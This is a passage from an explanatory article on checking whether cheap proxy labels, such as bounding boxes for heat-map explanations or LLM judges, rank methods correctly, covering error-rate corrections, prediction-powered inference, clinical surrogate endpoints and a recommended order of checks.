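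This is method-dependent error, which can also come from the scoring rule, as with tied pixels and thresholds, or from comparing methods on different classifiers. More proxy labels can't reveal the problem, because a score of 0.55 fits a method that is faithful 70 per cent of the time with $se = 0.7$ and one that is faithful 50 per cent of the time with $se = 0.9$ equally well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly concludes that when a judge prefers a certain style of answer, its comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of an answer from that preference. The paper's remedies include using a few trusted labels to test the assumption for each judge and task.

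### Correcting the score with a few reference measurements

If a researcher knows $se$ and $sp$, the first formula can be solved for $T$:

$$T = \frac{\text{score}+sp-1}{se+sp-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for language-model judges. Estimating the two rates once and reusing them for every method can widen a false lead. For example, if A's hit rate has fallen to 0.7, correcting its score of 0.55 with the shared rates of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.50, while B's score correctly becomes 0.60, so B's false lead grows from 7 points to 10.

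Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoids estimating error rates. It needs cheap labels on $N$ cases and both cheap and reference measurements on a smaller random sample of $n$ cases. With $f$ for the cheap label and $Y$ for the reference measurement, the estimate is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j)$$

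The first term is the ordinary benchmark score, and the second adds the average difference between the reference and the label. If the label makes a method's score 15 points too low on average, the second term adds about 15 points back. This works for any pattern of errors, as long as the small sample is random and comes from the same method and kind of image. But it corrects the score only towards the chosen reference, so any flaw in that reference remains.

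The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-Y)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

For method A with equal errors, the label wrongly fails 7 per cent of all explanations and wrongly passes 6 per cent. The variance of $f-Y$ is therefore about 0.13. With 10,000 proxy labels and 200 reference measurements, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.130}{200}+\frac{0.214}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.026$$

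The 200 reference measurements alone would give 0.032. Adding 10,000 cheap labels therefore has the same effect as increasing the reference sample to about 313.

The gain is modest because the label disagrees with the reference in 13 per cent of cases, and we can estimate how far those errors cancel out only from the 200 reference measurements. Those measurements account for about 97 per cent of the variance, so collecting 100,000 proxy labels instead of 10,000 would barely change the standard error. Raising both the label's $se$ and $sp$ to 0.95 would reduce the standard error to 0.016. Keeping the same label but taking 800 reference measurements would reduce it to 0.014.

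*PPI++* (2023) points out that a poor label can even make the estimate worse than one from the reference sample alone. To prevent this, it multiplies the cheap labels by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the variance. A useless label gets a weight near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the reference measurements. The next table compares the estimates with and without this weight on the running example, using the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

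| Method | Proxy score | Average correction | Corrected score | Standard error, 200 references alone | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, equal errors | 0.69 | +0.01 | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| A, hit rate 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| B | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

The corrections shown are those expected from the unweighted version. They restore the right order even when A's hit rate has fallen, but each method needs its own reference sample. The shared correction's main advantage is that it needs only one reference sample, but it is less precise. With error rates estimated from 200 cases, its standard error for A under equal errors would be about 0.034. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples.

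*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the weighted version to comparisons of two translation systems. When cheap labels are plentiful, the share of expensive labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the cheap and expensive score differences, so a correlation of 0.7 would save about half and one of 0.3 only 9 per cent. Even a negative correlation can save labels, because the weight can be negative. On six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, testing both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using different inputs, although this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

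The reduction in reference measurements may be limited for the strongest models, whose judges are often no better than the models they judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that using such a judge is at best equivalent to doubling the reference sample, and they found smaller reductions in practice. Their limit applies to language-model judges, but the example with boxes gives a similar result. For A with equal errors, the weighted version is equivalent to 1.9 times as many reference measurements.

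### A reversal in real data

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how unequal errors affect a real comparison. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy.

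| Estimate | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.048 | – |
| Judge's raw scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The shared correction made the false result much worse, as it did for methods A and B. Weighted prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Correction therefore can't fully make up for a label that barely separates good from bad.

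On mathematics questions, the judge's J differed less between the two models, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models' true accuracies were only 0.003 apart, but the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. So failing to find a difference in error rates is weak evidence that a shared correction is safe, especially when the methods are close.

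### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial may take years to show whether a drug prevents disability or death, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or early relapses. In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making* explains that the main criterion is that the surrogate capture all of the outcome's dependence on treatment. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome.

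For explanations, this would mean

$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{label result, method}) = P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{label result})$$

The label ranks the methods correctly if maps that pass the box test are more likely to be faithful than maps that fail, and if a map that passes is equally likely to be faithful whichever method produced it.

But a label can preserve the ranking without meeting Prentice's criterion. In the example with equal errors, 91 per cent of A's passing maps are faithful, compared with 87 per cent of B's, because more of A's maps are faithful to begin with. The criterion suits a surrogate through which the treatment works, as when a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. A hit inside a box doesn't make a map faithful, so equal error rates are usually the more natural condition for cheap labels.

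*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since the surrogate has to account for the whole treatment effect. But the usual statistical test can be too easy to pass. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* tests first-year relapses as a surrogate for disability in multiple sclerosis, and requires the treatment effect to become statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate. In a small trial, that can happen because there are too few patients to detect the effect.

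Meeting the criterion doesn't prove that the surrogate causes the outcome either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the approach ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. It also describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. A drug could lower blood pressure and still shorten lives through a side effect. Similarly, smoothing a heat map could move its peak into the box while blurring away the evidence the classifier used.

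*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* concludes that Prentice's criteria remain conceptually important but have limited practical use. One alternative is to combine many trials and check whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. For explanations, the equivalent check would be whether differences in scores from cheap labels predict differences in the reference measurement across many pairs of methods.

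### When methods are trained toward the label

A label that ranks methods correctly may stop doing so once developers try to improve their scores on it. Suppose the developers of method B train it to highlight prominent objects. Its maps are still faithful 60 per cent of the time, but now 95 per cent of the faithful maps and 80 per cent of the unfaithful ones pass. B's score rises from 0.62 to 0.89, far above A's 0.69. The estimates of $se$ and $sp$ were originally correct but no longer apply to B.

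Even direct tests can be gamed. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this for comprehensiveness, the deletion test, using text classifiers. They added a second classifier that detects whether the input is a whole film review, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words. The system returns the original model's answer for whole reviews, but gives zero confidence in the predicted label when the input is only the remaining words.

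Adding a classifier raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on the model's attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, without changing the explanations or the accuracy on whole reviews. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the added classifier, higher than the 0.38 that LIME, an explanation method, scored without it.

This manipulation was deliberate and required control over the model. A hospital testing explanations of another company's fixed classifier would not face quite the same risk from the explanation method's developers. But ordinary tuning can have a milder effect. If developers try fifty versions of a method and keep the one with the best box score, they select partly for better explanations and partly for agreement with the label's mistakes.

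A higher score can also mean that the classifier has learned to use the object during training. Only new reference measurements on the trained system can show what has changed.

### A check that compares the wrong boxes

Researchers sometimes collect expensive labels but use them in a way that leaves the cheap label untested. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that compares a photograph with a trusted original, then has a vision-language model describe any edit and draw a box around it. Many of the edited photographs had no annotated box, only a description of the edit's location, which the researchers converted into a rough box. "Left side", for example, became the left half of the image.

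Such boxes can be very inaccurate. If the edit covers a square one fifth as wide and one fifth as high as the image, or 4 per cent of its area, a model that outlines the edit perfectly gets an IoU of 0.08 with the left half, while a model that marks the entire left half gets 1.

To check the rough boxes, Li and colleagues compared the model's boxes with human-drawn ones on 50 pairs of photographs. The average IoU was 0.500 for the ordinary model and 0.597 with their additions. They acknowledge that this "does not directly validate the text-derived proxy". Validating it directly would require comparing the rough boxes with the human ones. They also selected pairs for which the model had drawn a box, which can exclude some of its worst failures.

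The comparison suggests that the additions improve localisation on the selected pairs, in agreement with the rough boxes. But with only two systems, even an uninformative label would put them in the right order half the time. A better check would draw a random sample from all edited pairs with a usable description, count missing boxes as failures, and compare the rough boxes with human ones. It would then test whether replacing the rough boxes with the human ones changes each system's score by the same amount. Murtaza and colleagues' study of bird photographs came closer, because it compared software-made boxes with human ones and checked how many pairs of methods kept their order.

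### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, since a failure there can save the cost of the later ones.

1. State the claim. It should name the classifier, the kind of image and what "faithful" means, such as that the prediction depends on the highlighted region. This determines the reference measurement, which would be human boxes for a claim about finding objects and people's performance for a claim about usefulness.

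2. Run trivial baselines on the same images with the same scoring rule. A baseline that ignores the model is rarely faithful, so its score is a rough estimate of $1-sp$ for maps like its own. Pointing at the centre of every VOC07 photograph scored 69.5 per cent, which suggests a correct rejection rate of only about 0.3 for such maps. For claims about usefulness, the baselines should include people without explanations. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues found an accuracy of 80.8 per cent for the classifier alone, 84.8 for people who saw its confidence score, and at most 88.8 for people who also saw a heat map. Only about half of the improvement over the classifier could therefore have come from the heat map.

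3. Change the type of label, for example from boxes to keypoints, and then the scoring rule. If the methods change places, at least one version of the test treats them unequally. If they keep their order, both labels may still share a false assumption, such as that the classifier uses the object.

4. Intervene on images where the methods disagree. If one map highlights the train and another the rails, hide each in turn and measure the change in the classifier's output. Hiding or blurring parts has already exposed concept scores that barely depend on the part they name. A few dozen such cases can reveal why the label fails, but they can't show how often, because the researcher chose them for being unusual.

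5. Relabel a random subset with the reference measurement. Choose the images before looking at the scores, use the same ones for every method, and count missing outputs as failures. Then correct each method's score with its own reference measurements.

6. Compare the label's errors across methods, reporting $se$ and $sp$ for each with confidence intervals. In the running example, 200 images per method would easily detect a fall in A's hit rate from 0.9 to 0.7. They would miss a fall to 0.8 more than a third of the time, although that is enough to erase A's lead. If the error rates differ or the intervals are wide, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

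Anyone who later retrains a method, or tunes it on the label, needs new reference measurements and has to repeat the last two steps.
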